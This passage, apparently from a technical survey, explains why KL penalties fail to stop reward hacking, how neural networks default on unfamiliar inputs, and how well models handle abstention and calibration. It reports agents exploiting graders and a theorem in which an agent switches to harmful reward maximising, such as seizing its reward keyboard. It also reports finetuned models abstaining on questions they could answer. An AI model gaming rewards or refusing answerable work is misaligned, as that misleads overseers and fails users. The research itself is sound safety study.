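If $\lambda = 1$ and the door is worth 10 points more than the usual route, the odds of the agent taking the door go from 99-to-1 against to about 222-to-1 in favour. If $q$ gave the door a probability of zero, no reward could make the agent use it. The protection therefore depends on the imitator giving extremely low probabilities to things people would never do.

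### Why an ideal imitator leaves room

Cohen and colleagues argue that a very good imitator won't do this in unfamiliar situations. They consider a Bayesian imitator whose hypotheses about the person include every policy a computer program could follow. Each extra bit of program length again halves the prior weight.

The argument starts from the imitator's ignorance. If the person has never steered the robot during a fire alarm, the records can't rule out much about what the person would do during one, so an open-minded imitator has to give some probability to many things the person would never do. Its prior favours short programs, so simple behaviours get more of that probability than complicated ones. Maximising reward can be simple in this sense, because "search for the plan with the highest total reward" is a short instruction even if the resulting plan is intricate. An agent trained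 for reward looks for such behaviour, and the imitator already gives that behaviour enough probability to keep the penalty small.

The danger is greatest where near-maximal reward requires something harmful, like seizing the keyboard on which operators type the rewards. The theorem concerns an event $E$ that happens for the first time. For any score $v$ below the best achievable, some policy scores more than $v$ from then on, with a total divergence from the imitator, in bits, of less than

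$$K(U) + K(E) + K(v\,\xi(h)) + d.$$

Here $K(x)$ is the length of the shortest program that computes $x$. $K(U)$ is small if the agent's score $U$ is the sum of its rewards, and $K(E)$ is small if the event $E$ is easy to recognise. In the third term, $\xi(h)$ is the probability that the Bayesian model gave to the history $h$ so far. The search for a good policy uses the product $v\,\xi(h)$ to determine when to stop. Computing this product could take a long program, but a slightly different $v$ may allow a shorter one. The constant $d$ covers some general-purpose code, such as a search procedure.

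For each hypothesis about the person, the proof builds a variant that behaves identically until $E$ happens, then switches to maximising reward. If the switch adds $\Delta$ bits to the program, the variant has at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times the original's weight. Until $E$ happens, the two make the same predictions, so no evidence can change the ratio of their weights. Together, the variants hold at least $2^{-\Delta}$ of the posterior, so the agent's total penalty for switching is at most $\Delta$ bits.

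Suppose $\Delta$ is 100 bits, or 69 nats. With $\lambda = 1$, the total penalty for the switch is at most 69 points, however long the agent runs afterwards. If the switch adds 0.01 points per step, the gain exceeds the penalty within about 7,000 steps.

More records of the person barely help, because the bound doesn't directly depend on the amount of data. More data only raises $K(E)$, as simple events gradually stop being new. But the agent can imitate the person without penalty until a simple new event occurs, and there is always another one. For example, the clock will reach step $10^{12}$, a number with a very short description. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

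The pessimistic agent of Cohen and Hutter is safe because of almost the same construction. It avoids causing $E$ because one of its hypotheses is a false world that gives no reward after $E$. With the KL penalty, a false hypothesis that the person would start maximising reward after $E$ allows the agent to do the same. The effects differ because the pessimistic agent plans for the worst of its hypotheses, while the KL penalty uses the average of the imitator's. If the imitator assigns 99% probability to the person avoiding the door, going through adds 4.6 nats to the penalty, but if it assigns 50%, going through adds only 0.7. The combined system is therefore less cautious when the imitator is less certain that the person would avoid an action.

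Switching to another measure of distance doesn't easily solve the problem. Cohen and colleagues show that under a limit on total variation distance, a common alternative, only reward-maximising actions become more likely, even if the reference is the trusted person rather than an imitation.

### The silent teacher

Cohen and colleagues looked for this effect in a language model, Mixtral-8x7B, before any training for reward. The agent played a teacher in a written conversation, and Mixtral served as both the student and the imitator. After each student reply, the agent received a reward between 0 and 1 based on how positive a sentiment classifier rated the reply. Each conversation lasted 256 tokens (words or parts of words), and the agent had a fixed KL budget of 10 or 20 nats per conversation. The researchers had first tried the usual per-token penalty, but couldn't find a good setting. Either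 the agent found a strategy whose reward made the penalty negligible, or the penalty was so strong that the agent never learned.

The agents learned to send empty messages. When the teacher was silent, the student tended to be silent too, and the classifier scored an empty reply as neutral, worth 0.5. Short exchanges also left room for more rewards. With a budget of 20 nats, the agent used much of it on the first few empty messages. After that, Mixtral predicted more silence, so continuing used almost none of the budget. The agent also switched from double to single line spacing to fit in more exchanges. With 10 nats, the agent followed the same strategy less reliably.

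Another language model, GPT-3.5-turbo, compared pairs of transcripts and judged the original Mixtral teacher better than the 10-nat agent in 84.7% of pairs and better than the 20-nat agent in 88.7%. When the researchers doubled the length of the conversations without raising the budget, the average divergence per token halved, but the 20-nat agents sent empty messages more often and the 10-nat agents sent them about as often as before. Low divergence per token is therefore a poor guide to how much an agent's behavior has changed.

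A budget of 10 nats lets an agent regularly do something that the imitator does in only about one in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues think it implausible that 22,000 real conversations would include a teacher who repeatedly answers a student with silence. If they are right, the agents' behaviour was further from that of real people than from that of the imitator. But their view is a guess about the training data, and the experiment had no agent held close to real human behaviour for comparison.

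The researchers acknowledge that the experiment doesn't test whether maximising reward is simple, since silence is a simple behaviour that happened to earn high reward. They also describe the model and the training as too weak to show the full failure the theorem describes. The theorem's main point is that the limit loosens as situations become less familiar, but the results don't show this because the researchers did not vary how unfamiliar the conversation was.

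### Are real imitators humble?

Some neural networks have the opposite fault. Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, trained networks to imitate experts on simulated robot tasks. Each network predicted an average action $\mu_0$ and a spread $\sigma_0$. Away from the demonstrations the spread collapsed toward zero, so the imitator was most certain where it knew least. The KL penalty then becomes enormous, because for an agent with average action $\mu$ it includes the term

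$$\frac{(\mu - \mu_0)^2}{2\sigma_0^2}.$$

At a distance of one unit from the imitator's prediction, this term is 0.5 if the spread is 1 and 5,000 if the spread is 0.01. The penalty kept the agent close to bad predictions and made learning slow and unstable.

Rudner and colleagues replaced the networks with Gaussian processes, which stay uncertain away from the data, and the agents learned much better. The improvement came from the same uncertainty that Cohen and colleagues regard as a loophole. The two findings are compatible because freedom in unfamiliar places helps when the reward is right, as in the robot tasks, and is dangerous when the reward is wrong.

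It is hard to say which kind of imitator a large language model resembles. Cohen and colleagues cite an argument by Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, that neural networks generalise well because they approximate a preference for short programs. This argument gives a reason to expect the simplicity prior, but it doesn't measure whether models have one. The silent teacher result is more direct evidence, since Mixtral assigned a high probability to continuing a simple and unusual pattern.

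Some ways to gain reward with little KL penalty don't depend on a simplicity prior. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) analyses models that earn reward when their final answer agrees with the majority of their own attempts. The KL penalty adds up over tokens, so changing the few tokens of the answer adds far less penalty than changing the reasoning before it. A model can collect most of the reward by always giving the same answer. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) proves that the penalty can also fail if very large errors in the reward are common enough. Suppose the imitator produces some output once in a billion times and the reward model wrongly gives it a million points. An agent that produces it once in a thousand times gains 1,000 points on average, with a divergence of about 0.013 nats. If large errors are rare enough and unrelated to true quality, the penalty works as intended.

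### Training in practice

Much of current practice no longer fits the description that Cohen and colleagues gave in 2024, when they wrote that all leading language models were agents with a KL penalty toward a purely predictive model. The reference is often a model that developers have already fine-tuned on chosen examples, according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, and many developers have dropped the penalty. The developers of *GLM-5* (2026), a large Chinese model, removed it from their training for reasoning "to accelerate RL improvement". Lambert also lists the Kimi models from K2 to K3. In Lambert's own work on agents that use a computer terminal, a small penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so the final version had none.

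Dropping the penalty doesn't solve the problem the theorem identifies, because it removes the explicit limit. Lambert notes that reinforcement learning on a model's own outputs tends to stay fairly close to the starting model even without a penalty, though this isn't guaranteed. *GUI-Libra* (2026) found that agents for graphical interfaces benefited from a penalty. Without one, their behaviour became less varied early on, and their scores on recorded tasks predicted their success on live ones less well.

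A limit tight enough to prevent reward hacking may also prevent learning. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), a model trained on coding tasks learned to exploit its grader in 49.8% of cases. A heavier KL penalty suppressed this, but accuracy stayed within 3 points of the untrained model's, so the penalty worked largely by keeping the model from learning. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) instead steered training away from solutions where a small change in the model changes the reward sharply. This did better than a KL penalty on several language tasks, but it may still settle on a wrong solution where the reward is flat.

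*Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) compares the ideal KL-penalised policy with what training produces. In the ideal policy, two answers with equal reward keep the same relative odds as in the reference model. If the reference model gives the right answer 40% of the time and a wrong answer that the grader also accepts 5% of the time, the odds stay at 8 to 1 at any penalty strength, so a stronger penalty does not help the right answer against the wrong one. As all other answers disappear, the wrong answer's share rises to 11%.

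Li and colleagues then trained a tiny network on 64 multiplication problems for reward alone. At the start, wrong answers made up 12.8% of what the grader accepted. When each wrong answer was acceptable on only one problem, this share fell to 2.5%, because training on the other problems discouraged it. When the grader accepted the same wrong answer on every problem, the share ended at 16% on average, with wide variation between runs, and a higher learning rate raised it by 60 percentage points. Real training can do better or worse than the ideal case, depending on details that the theorem leaves out.

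### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose keeping the KL limit but replacing the imitator with one from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021). This imitator selects plausible models of the person by the rule that Bengio and colleagues later used for their guardrail, in which a smaller $\alpha$ includes more models. It then gives each action the lowest probability that any of those models gives it. If the models disagree, these probabilities add up to less than one, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks the person.

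Suppose one plausible model of the robot's driver gives the usual route 90% and the door 10%, while another gives the usual route 100%. The cautious imitator uses the lowest probability for each action, so it takes the usual route 90% of the time, never takes the door, and asks for help the remaining 10% of the time. An ordinary Bayesian imitator that weighted both models equally would give the door 5%, and an agent allowed to diverge from that imitator by 3 nats could go through it. Because the cautious imitator gives the door zero probability, an agent held to any finite limit on divergence from it could not go through.

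As with the guardrail, a small enough $\alpha$ very probably keeps the true model of the person among the plausible ones throughout. The imitator's probabilities are then never higher than the person's own, so a KL limit relative to this imitator is at least as strict as one relative to the person. The chance that the imitator asks for help also shrinks toward zero over time. In a small simulation, the imitator chose restaurants for three fussy clients of a travel agency, who would quit if the recommendations clearly stopped matching their tastes. Over 20 runs, it asked for help an average of 487 times per run, on about 4% of the recommendations, and no client quit.

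That imitator had about half a million possible models of the person, all of the same simple form and including the true one. Nobody knows how to build a practical version for language. Designers would also have to estimate the true model's prior weight to set $\alpha$. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a group of separately trained models might approximate the plausible set, but they are reluctant to rely on such a group where a catastrophe is possible, because it could leave out the model that matters.

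Even if cautious imitation worked, it would limit what the agent could achieve. In a LessWrong discussion of the paper *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, one commenter objects that the plan works only until someone wants an AI to do what people can't. Cohen and colleagues partly concede this, and aim for performance somewhat above human level without being catastrophic. Another commenter argues that people can judge results well beyond the range of their own behaviour. For example, a person could reasonably reward an AI for curing malaria, even if no person would have taken some of the steps. At each such step the cautious imitator would have to stop and ask a person, who might not know the answer.

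## What a neural network falls back on when an input is unfamiliar

Cohen and colleagues' cautious imitator asks for help when its models of a person make different predictions. Most trained networks have no such rule and produce an output for every input, even one so unfamiliar that the training data give little indication of what the output should be. In place of networks, Rudner and colleagues used a Gaussian process, a statistical method that relies on a prior written down by the designer when the data provide little guidance.

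### A default that someone writes down

The designer of a Gaussian process chooses a prior mean $m$, a prior variance $s^2$ and a kernel, which sets how closely the outputs at two inputs go together. With the most common kernels, this connection fades to nothing as the inputs get further apart. Suppose the process knows that the output at one input is exactly $y$, and a new input lies at distance $d$ from it, in units that the designer also chooses. With one standard kernel, the prediction has

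$$\text{mean} = m + e^{-d^2/2}(y-m), \qquad \text{variance} = s^2\left(1-e^{-d^2}\right).$$

For the bird system, let $y = 0.75$ be the average reward for answering on familiar pictures, and let the designer choose $m=-1.5$ and $s^2 = 1$:

| Distance from familiar pictures | Predicted reward for answering | Variance | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 | 0 | answer |
| 0.5 | 0.49 | 0.22 | answer |
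| 1 | −0.14 | 0.63 | abstain |
| 2 | −1.20 | 0.98 | abstain |
| 3 | −1.48 | 1.00 | abstain |

Far from the data, the predicted mean and variance both return to their prior values. If the designer had chosen a prior mean of 0.5, the predicted reward would never fall below 0.5, and the system would answer on every picture. The variance would still rise to 1, but that doesn't affect the decisions of a system that uses only the mean.

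Nobody specifies a prior mean for an ordinary neural network, but in the idealised case of infinitely wide layers, the architecture helps determine what the network falls back on. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (2025) builds on the result that such a network, once trained, gives the same output as the mean of a Gaussian process whose kernel depends only on the architecture. The kernel's value for two inputs need not shrink as they move apart. For a standard fully connected network of this kind, there is always a training set that makes the predictions pathologically large. Adding one layer-normalisation step, which rescales the signals inside the network, keeps the predictions stable.

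### The best constant guess

In 2023, Kang and colleagues proposed a simple answer for real networks with high-dimensional inputs, such as images and text. As inputs become less familiar, the outputs tend to drift toward the best constant guess, which is the single output that would do best on the training data if the network had to ignore its input:

$$f^* = \arg\min_f \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N \mathcal{L}(f, y_i).$$

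Here $y_i$ are the correct outputs for the $N$ training examples and $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss, the measure of error that training reduces. The guess therefore depends on the loss. Kang and colleagues tested three:

| Loss | What the network predicts | Best constant guess |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | a probability for each label | how common each label is in the training data |
| Squared error | the reward for each option | the average reward for each option |
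| Gaussian log-loss | a number and a spread around it | the average number, with a wide spread |

The researchers trained networks on eight datasets. Five contained labelled photographs, two contained images from which the network had to estimate a number (in one case, a person's age), and one contained Amazon reviews. The unfamiliar inputs included noisy photographs, sketches, clip art, blurred faces, and reviews by other customers. For each test set, the researchers compared the novelty score described in the opening section with the average distance between the network's predictions and the best constant guess. The distance shrank as the score rose, and this pattern was fairly consistent across losses and architectures.

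Networks trained with the Gaussian loss predicted a larger spread as inputs became less familiar. Outputs shrinking toward zero can't explain this, though they could explain why a classifier's probabilities become more even.

The evidence is weaker for text than for images. The researchers used only one text dataset, and to enlarge the shift, they kept only the unfamiliar reviews that were misclassified. Classifiers are often less confident when they are wrong, so this selection could itself have brought the predictions closer to the constant.

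### Why the input loses its influence

Each layer of a network multiplies the incoming signals by a table of weights and adds fixed numbers called biases. Kang and colleagues found that signals from familiar inputs lie mostly in the few directions to which the weights respond. More of the signal from an unfamiliar input lies in other directions, so the multiplication loses more of it, and these losses compound from layer to layer. As a hypothetical example, if each of five layers passed on only 60% as much of an unfamiliar signal as of a familiar one, the unfamiliar signal would end up about 8% as strong as the familiar one.

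The biases stay the same whatever the input, so they determine more of the output as the signal from the input fades. The researchers calculated what the last layers would produce with no incoming signal, and the result was close to the best constant guess. They saw the signal fade in small networks for digits and objects, with and without normalisation layers, and in a larger network trained on ImageNet photographs.

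*Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans* (2024) offers one reason why the biases hold such a good guess. Bias terms drive a network toward the best constant guess early in training, when its outputs mainly reflect the average of the correct answers. Kang and colleagues also studied a simplified network with a single bias at the end, and proved that this bias depends only on the training examples that the network separates by the narrowest margin. The bias comes close to the best constant guess if those examples have the same mix of labels as the full training set, but they may not.

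### Strange inputs that do not lead to the default

Predictions do not drift toward the constant when an unfamiliar input contains more of what the network responds to. Kang and colleagues used a standard form of attack, altering images of digits to increase a classifier's error as much as possible. The altered images counted as less familiar than the originals, but they produced stronger signals in the network and predictions further from the constant.

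Something similar happened by accident with the network that estimated ages. Blurring a face moved the estimate toward the default, as expected, but adding impulse noise, which speckles the picture, moved it away from the default and toward older ages. The researchers suspect that the network had learned to treat uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles. Someone who knew only that the speckled pictures were unfamiliar would have wrongly predicted a shift toward the default.

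Networks can also extend a trend instead of falling back. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) contrasts networks that continue the last straight piece of their fit indefinitely with networks that converge on a constant. Label probabilities can't grow without limit because they must add up to one, and normalisation layers keep signals within bounds. The paper adds that the constant can be more dangerous, since people are less likely to question a plausible, middling number than an absurd one. For example, if an age estimator returns 33 for a photograph of a lamp, someone who sees only the number can't tell that it's a mistake.

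Some networks do have a written prior. TabPFN and TabICL, which fill in missing entries in tables, learn from millions of artificial datasets that their developers generate from such a prior. Within each dataset, the examples and test cases come from the same process, so the prior includes no test cases that differ systematically from the examples. Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026) warn in *When to Trust a PFN* that such a network can become less accurate without any visible sign when new cases drift far from the examples. They also tested a version of TabPFN trained on artificial data that change over time. The shift remained harmful on every dataset where it had been harmful before, so a prior that allows for change in general may still not cover the change that occurs.

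### When the default is to abstain

Whether the best constant guess is cautious depends on the task. With ten equally common labels, a reward of 1 for a right answer and a loss of 4 for a wrong one, always giving the same label earns on average

$$0.1 \times 1 + 0.9 \times (-4) = -3.5.$$

Abstaining earns 0, so a network that predicts rewards abstains by default when an input is unfamiliar. It switches to abstaining once the predicted reward for its best answer falls below zero. If that prediction is 0.75 on a familiar picture and moves in a straight line toward −3.5 as pictures become less familiar, it crosses zero after 18% of the distance.

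A different mix of training data can reverse this. Suppose 90% of the bird system's training pictures show sparrows. Always answering "sparrow" then earns $0.9 - 0.4 = 0.5$ points on average, so the system would increasingly call strange pictures sparrows. A small penalty for errors has a similar effect. With ten equally common birds, guessing beats abstaining whenever the penalty is below 1/9. The default is the response that scores best on average over the training data, so it's cautious on unfamiliar inputs only if the rewards and the mix of labels favor abstaining.

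Kang and colleagues compared their reward predictor with the ordinary classifier and with an ideal benchmark, a classifier whose probabilities they had corrected using the unfamiliar test images. The gap between the reward predictor and the benchmark was much smaller than the gap between the ordinary classifier and the reward predictor. But the researchers didn't apply the 0.8 threshold to the ordinary classifier's probabilities, so in practice it had no way to abstain. If its top probability falls linearly from 0.95 toward 0.1, it also drops below 0.8 after 18% of the way. The experiment therefore shows the value of connecting the default to a safe action, which a designer could do with either kind of network.

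### Language models and unfamiliar finetuning examples

A language model is first pretrained to predict a huge body of text, then finetuned on a smaller set of examples to learn how to respond to people. In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) argue that a model's default response to unfamiliar inputs comes from the finetuning examples that call for knowledge the pretrained model lacks.

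On familiar examples, the model can reduce its loss by using what it already knows. On unfamiliar ones it can't, but it can still learn which kinds of response tend to go with them. The best it can do without knowledge is a blind guess,

$$P_{\text{unf}} = \arg\min_P \sum_{i \,\in\, \text{unfamiliar}} \mathcal{L}(P, s_i),$$

where $P$ is a distribution over responses and $s_i$ is the target response or reward for example $i$. This is the best constant guess again, except that the sum covers only the unfamiliar finetuning examples. Developers can therefore change the default without changing how the model learns to answer familiar questions.

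The researchers tested this on Llama 2 7B, a 2023 model with seven billion parameters. They first used MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice questions on school and professional subjects, and counted a question as unfamiliar if the pretrained model gave the correct letter a probability below about 70%. They finetuned one copy of the model on data whose correct letters were spread evenly over A to D, and another on data in which the correct letter for unfamiliar questions was always B or C. Both finetuned models favoured the correct letter on familiar test questions. On unfamiliar ones, the first model's predictions approached an even spread over the four letters, while the second's approached an even split between B and C.

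The next test used TriviaQA, the collection of short factual questions that Moon also used. The researchers counted a question as unfamiliar if the pretrained model got more than six of 12 sampled answers wrong. When they labelled every finetuning question with its correct answer, the finetuned model gave more wrong answers as questions became less familiar. When they relabelled the unfamiliar finetuning questions with "I don't know", the model increasingly gave that reply instead.

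A third model received as many "I don't know" labels as the second, but on randomly chosen questions. It also answered "I don't know", but no more often on unfamiliar questions than on familiar ones. So the number of labels does not explain the second model's caution. The labels had to be on questions the model could not answer, which differ from model to model.

Reinforcement learning changed the default through the reward instead. A right answer earned 2 points and a wrong one lost 3. Abstaining also lost 3 in one condition and earned 0 in the other. A random guess among four letters averages $0.25\times2 - 0.75\times3 = -1.75$, which is better than abstaining in the first condition but worse in the second. As questions became less familiar, the models in the first condition increasingly guessed and those in the second increasingly abstained. All of them had already abstained on 40% or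 50% of questions before this training, which matters because the reward can only reinforce abstention in a model that sometimes abstains.

### Conservative reward models

For long answers such as biographies, "I don't know" is a poor label, because the model can usually get some of the facts right. Developers can instead reward each true statement and penalise each false one. Checking every statement during training takes a lot of resources, so developers usually use a reward model, a second network that predicts the score. The reward model also lacks information about some facts, and in those cases it falls back on its own default.

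Kang and colleagues demonstrated this with reward models that predicted 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. Predictions for unfamiliar answers drifted toward 1 if all the unfamiliar finetuning examples were correct answers, and toward 0 if they were all incorrect. A default of 1 does more harm because the language model is then rewarded for inventing facts that the reward model cannot check. A reward model with a low default is "conservative" in the same sense as conservative Q-learning, which lowers the values of untried actions, but its low default comes from the choice of training examples rather than a penalty term.

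To build one, the researchers had Llama 2 7B write answers, scored them with an automatic fact-checking program, and trained a reward model that also started from Llama 2 7B. The two models therefore have the same gaps in knowledge. Answers on topics in those gaps were mostly made up, so the reward model's unfamiliar training examples mostly had low scores. A standard reward model learned from GPT-3.5's answers, which sometimes included facts that Llama lacked, so its unfamiliar examples included true statements with high scores. It greatly overestimated the rewards of answers on unfamiliar topics.

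The scoring program gave 2 points per true fact and took away 3 per false one, so a statement is worth making only if it has more than a 60% chance of being true. The average share of true facts in the finished models' answers was as follows:

| Training | Biographies | Film and book plots |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary finetuning on example answers | 47% | 45% |
| Reinforcement learning, standard reward model | 53% | 54% |
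| Reinforcement learning, conservative reward model | 64% | 80% |

The two kinds of reinforcement learning led to about the same number of true facts, so the gain came from producing fewer false ones. When asked about *Sam and Friends*, an old puppet show, the ordinarily finetuned model made up a small, yellow, furry dog who lives with a boy named Jimmy. The conservatively trained model described a series of short films featuring puppets, which is vaguer but nearly right.

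The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the low default, though. The conservative reward model was also trained on text much more like the text it later judged, which would help it even on familiar topics. And the same fact-checking program produced both the training scores and the final evaluation scores, so some of the gain could come from learning that program's scoring tendencies.

### Tests on newer language models

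In Song, Shi and Zhao (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, the reward was 1 for a correct answer to a mathematics problem and 0 for anything else, as is common when training models to reason. A guess then costs nothing, so by the logic of the earlier experiments the default should be to guess. The researchers compared this with training in which they had made 10% of the problems unanswerable, for instance by deleting a key number, and rewarded only "I don't know" on those. The table shows how often the trained models declined unanswerable questions:

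| Model | Mathematics, standard training | Mathematics, 10% unanswerable | Factual, standard training | Factual, 10% unanswerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% | 81% | 1% | 94% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% | 79% | 1% | 70% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% | 4% | 16% | 35% |

The two larger models changed their default almost completely, but the smallest hardly changed on mathematics. Accuracy on answerable problems fell by at most five points on four of the five test sets, and by three to ten points on a set of 40 competition problems.

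Song and colleagues conclude that the models learned to reason about the limits of their knowledge, because training on mathematics carried over to factual questions such as where all aliens live. But every factual question in the test was unanswerable, and all the answerable questions were mathematical, so a model that declined everything outside mathematics would have scored 100% on the factual test.

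*DeclineCraft* (2026) tested models on 1,000 questions, some answerable and some not. Developers had finetuned two of the models to abstain more. After finetuning, accuracy on answerable questions fell from 49.1% to 22.7% for the smaller model and from 57.9% to 24.5% for the larger one. Much of the drop came from abstaining on questions that other models got right. If the finetuned models had abstained mainly on questions they were likely to get wrong, the original models should have done badly on the questions they skipped. But the original models got 43.2% and 52.4% of those questions right, only five or six points below their overall accuracy. The finetuned models behaved more like the control trained with randomly placed "I don't know" labels than like the model trained with those labels on unfamiliar questions.

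Finetuning on unfamiliar examples can also worsen a model's answers to familiar questions. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) replaced known facts with unknown ones in the finetuning data of a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Performance dropped as the share of unknown facts rose, and this drop was accompanied by changes in how much the model relied on the key names in the question. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) studies the same harm in models of up to eight billion parameters, testing them on facts they knew well before finetuning.

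Other work suggests that language models don't automatically fall back on base rates when they lack information. A model that knows nothing about a person should, for example, give each occupation a probability equal to its frequency in the population. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) tested whether models do this for people absent from their training data, and found that hallucinations begin as soon as the models learn facts about the people who are in it. Learning to recall those facts seems to make models overconfident about people they have no information on.

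*Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) found internal signals in Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, that mark names as known or unknown. Strengthening the "unknown" signal made the chat model refuse almost every question, even one about a famous basketball player. Removing it made refusals much rarer. The signals were present before the model was finetuned for chat, so finetuning appears to have linked refusal to signals that already existed. This fits the 2024 account of finetuning, but it also means that a name wrongly marked as known can switch off the cautious default.

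None of these tests repeats the original measurement of drift on the largest current models. They show that training can still move the default in models with seven or eight billion parameters, but they don't show how sharply the default separates familiar from unfamiliar questions in larger models.

### Robots that repeat a memorised movement

Robots are a harder test because many of them learn from demonstrations in which someone always carries out the task. Doing nothing is rarely the correct action in those demonstrations, just as abstaining is never the correct label for an ordinary classifier. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) tested policies that turn camera images and written instructions into movements. When the researchers removed a bottle of salad dressing from the scene, the robot still reached for the bottle's usual place and grasped the air. When they replaced the instruction with a meaningless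 string of letters, the robot still picked up the dressing and tried to put it in the basket.

These robots fluently performed one complete memorised movement, rather than the vague, middling one that averaging over the demonstrations would give. *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (2026) found the same tendency in two robot architectures and traced it to narrow training data, in which the instruction alone was often enough to determine the movement. When the instruction named a new object, a robot could replay the movement for a different memorised task. The proposed remedy is training data in which the same instruction calls for different actions in visibly different scenes.

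These failures may not contradict the drift toward a constant. A missing bottle in a kitchen scene matters a great deal for the task, but the image is still very similar to the training scenes. A default that appears only when an input looks strange overall gives no protection in such cases.

### Putting uncertainty in deliberately

A single network's default output comes with no separate measure of the network's uncertainty. Mohammedalamen and colleagues' cautious planner measured uncertainty by how much an ensemble of networks disagreed. But ordinary training does not require the networks to disagree. *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer, 2018) points out that if an agent has never received a reward, every network in its ensemble may learn to predict zero everywhere, even in places the agent has never visited.

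Their remedy is to give each member a random network that never changes. Member $k$ predicts

$$Q_k(x) = f_k(x) + p_k(x),$$

where $p_k$ is the fixed random network and training adjusts only $f_k$. Suppose the true value of answering on familiar pictures is 0.75. One member's fixed part gives 0.3 there, so its trainable part learns to add 0.45. Another's gives −0.5, so its trainable part learns to add 1.25. On a strange picture the fixed parts might give −2 and 1. If the trainable parts carry over unchanged, the members now predict −1.55 and 2.25. They agree where there are data and disagree where there are none. An agent that averages them gets 0.35 and answers, while one that plans for the worse member abstains.

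Osband and colleagues prove that for linear models with Gaussian noise, this procedure gives exact samples from the Bayesian posterior, provided that each member also trains on a slightly different noisy copy of the data. For deep networks, the samples are only approximate. They also show that dropout, a popular alternative that estimates uncertainty by switching off random parts of a network, gives the same spread of predictions whether the data contain each example once or a thousand times. Unlike the uncertainty in a Beta prior, dropout's uncertainty does not depend on a count of observations.

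The main experiments used the fixed random networks for exploration. An agent moved down a grid with $N$ rows, going left or right at each step. Only a path that went right every time earned the reward of 1, and each step to the right carried a small penalty. With 60 rows, random choices would find that path about once in $10^{18}$ tries. For each attempt, the agent picked one of its 20 ensemble members at random and followed it throughout. Ensembles without the fixed networks failed as the grid grew, while the learning time with the fixed networks grew only as about $N^3$. In a task that required swinging up a pole and balancing it, of the methods compared, only the ensemble with the fixed networks earned a positive reward.

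The designer still has to choose the scale of the random outputs, and the results in *Montezuma's Revenge* depended heavily on it. This scale corresponds to the prior variance $s^2$ in a Gaussian process, so choosing it means specifying part of a prior.

### When the whole ensemble is wrong

Disagreement between an ensemble's members can disappear for reasons unrelated to what they have learned. If every member's output drifts toward the same best constant guess as inputs become very strange, the members will agree more closely just when disagreement would be most useful. *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (2024) describes another cause. A large model can act like an average over many smaller ones, and averages vary less than their parts. If each member in effect averages 100 independent submodels, the variance between members is a hundredth of the variance between submodels. The paper shows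 that disagreement falls in this way as the members get larger.

Even when an ensemble's members disagree, their disagreement may not match Bayesian uncertainty. *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization* (2024) studied models with far more adjustable parameters than data points. The ensemble's variance matched that of the corresponding Gaussian process under a special assumption about the models' random features, but differed substantially without it.

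Shared errors are a more serious problem when another system searches for them. Suppose each of $n$ reward models makes an error $c + e_i$, where $c$ is common to all of them and $e_i$ is its own. If the errors are independent, averaging leaves a variance of

$$\sigma_c^2 + \frac{\sigma_e^2}{n}.$$

With both variances equal to 1, the total is 2 for one model, 1.25 for four and 1.01 for a hundred. Adding models never brings it below 1. The disagreement between models depends only on the $e_i$, so it can't be used to detect $c$. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) develops this argument for AI judges and notes that judges with related training data and architectures can share the errors that are found through optimisation.

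Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found such errors in practice. Ensembles of reward models reduced the exploitation of mistakes in the reward, and worked better when their members were pretrained separately, not just finetuned separately. But some exploits still worked against every member. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) combined four language models from different developers and rewarded a model for mathematics solutions that all four tended to judge correct. Accuracy improved at first but fell with longer training, while the four judges' average approval continued to rise.

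## How well language models judge what they do not know

A single language model can estimate how likely its answer is to be right, so a warning about that answer does not require an ensemble. The model sometimes gives this estimate as a number in its reply. Developers can also read it from the probability that the model assigns to the answer.

### Ranking, calibration and declining

A language model needs three abilities to use confidence well. Ranking means giving right answers higher confidence than wrong ones. Calibration means matching confidence to how often its answers are right. Declining means withholding an answer when confidence is too low.

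Suppose a model answers 100 questions and states one of three confidence levels each time:

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Actual rate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 40 | 28 | 70% | 25 points |
| 75% | 30 | 18 | 60% | 15 points |
| 55% | 30 | 12 | 40% | 15 points |

Expected calibration error, or ECE, averages the gaps and gives each group $b$ a weight equal to its share of the answers:

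$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\lvert \text{rate}_b - \text{confidence}_b \rvert = 0.4(0.25) + 0.3(0.15) + 0.3(0.15) = 0.19.$$

The usual measure of ranking is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. This model's AUC is 0.64, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

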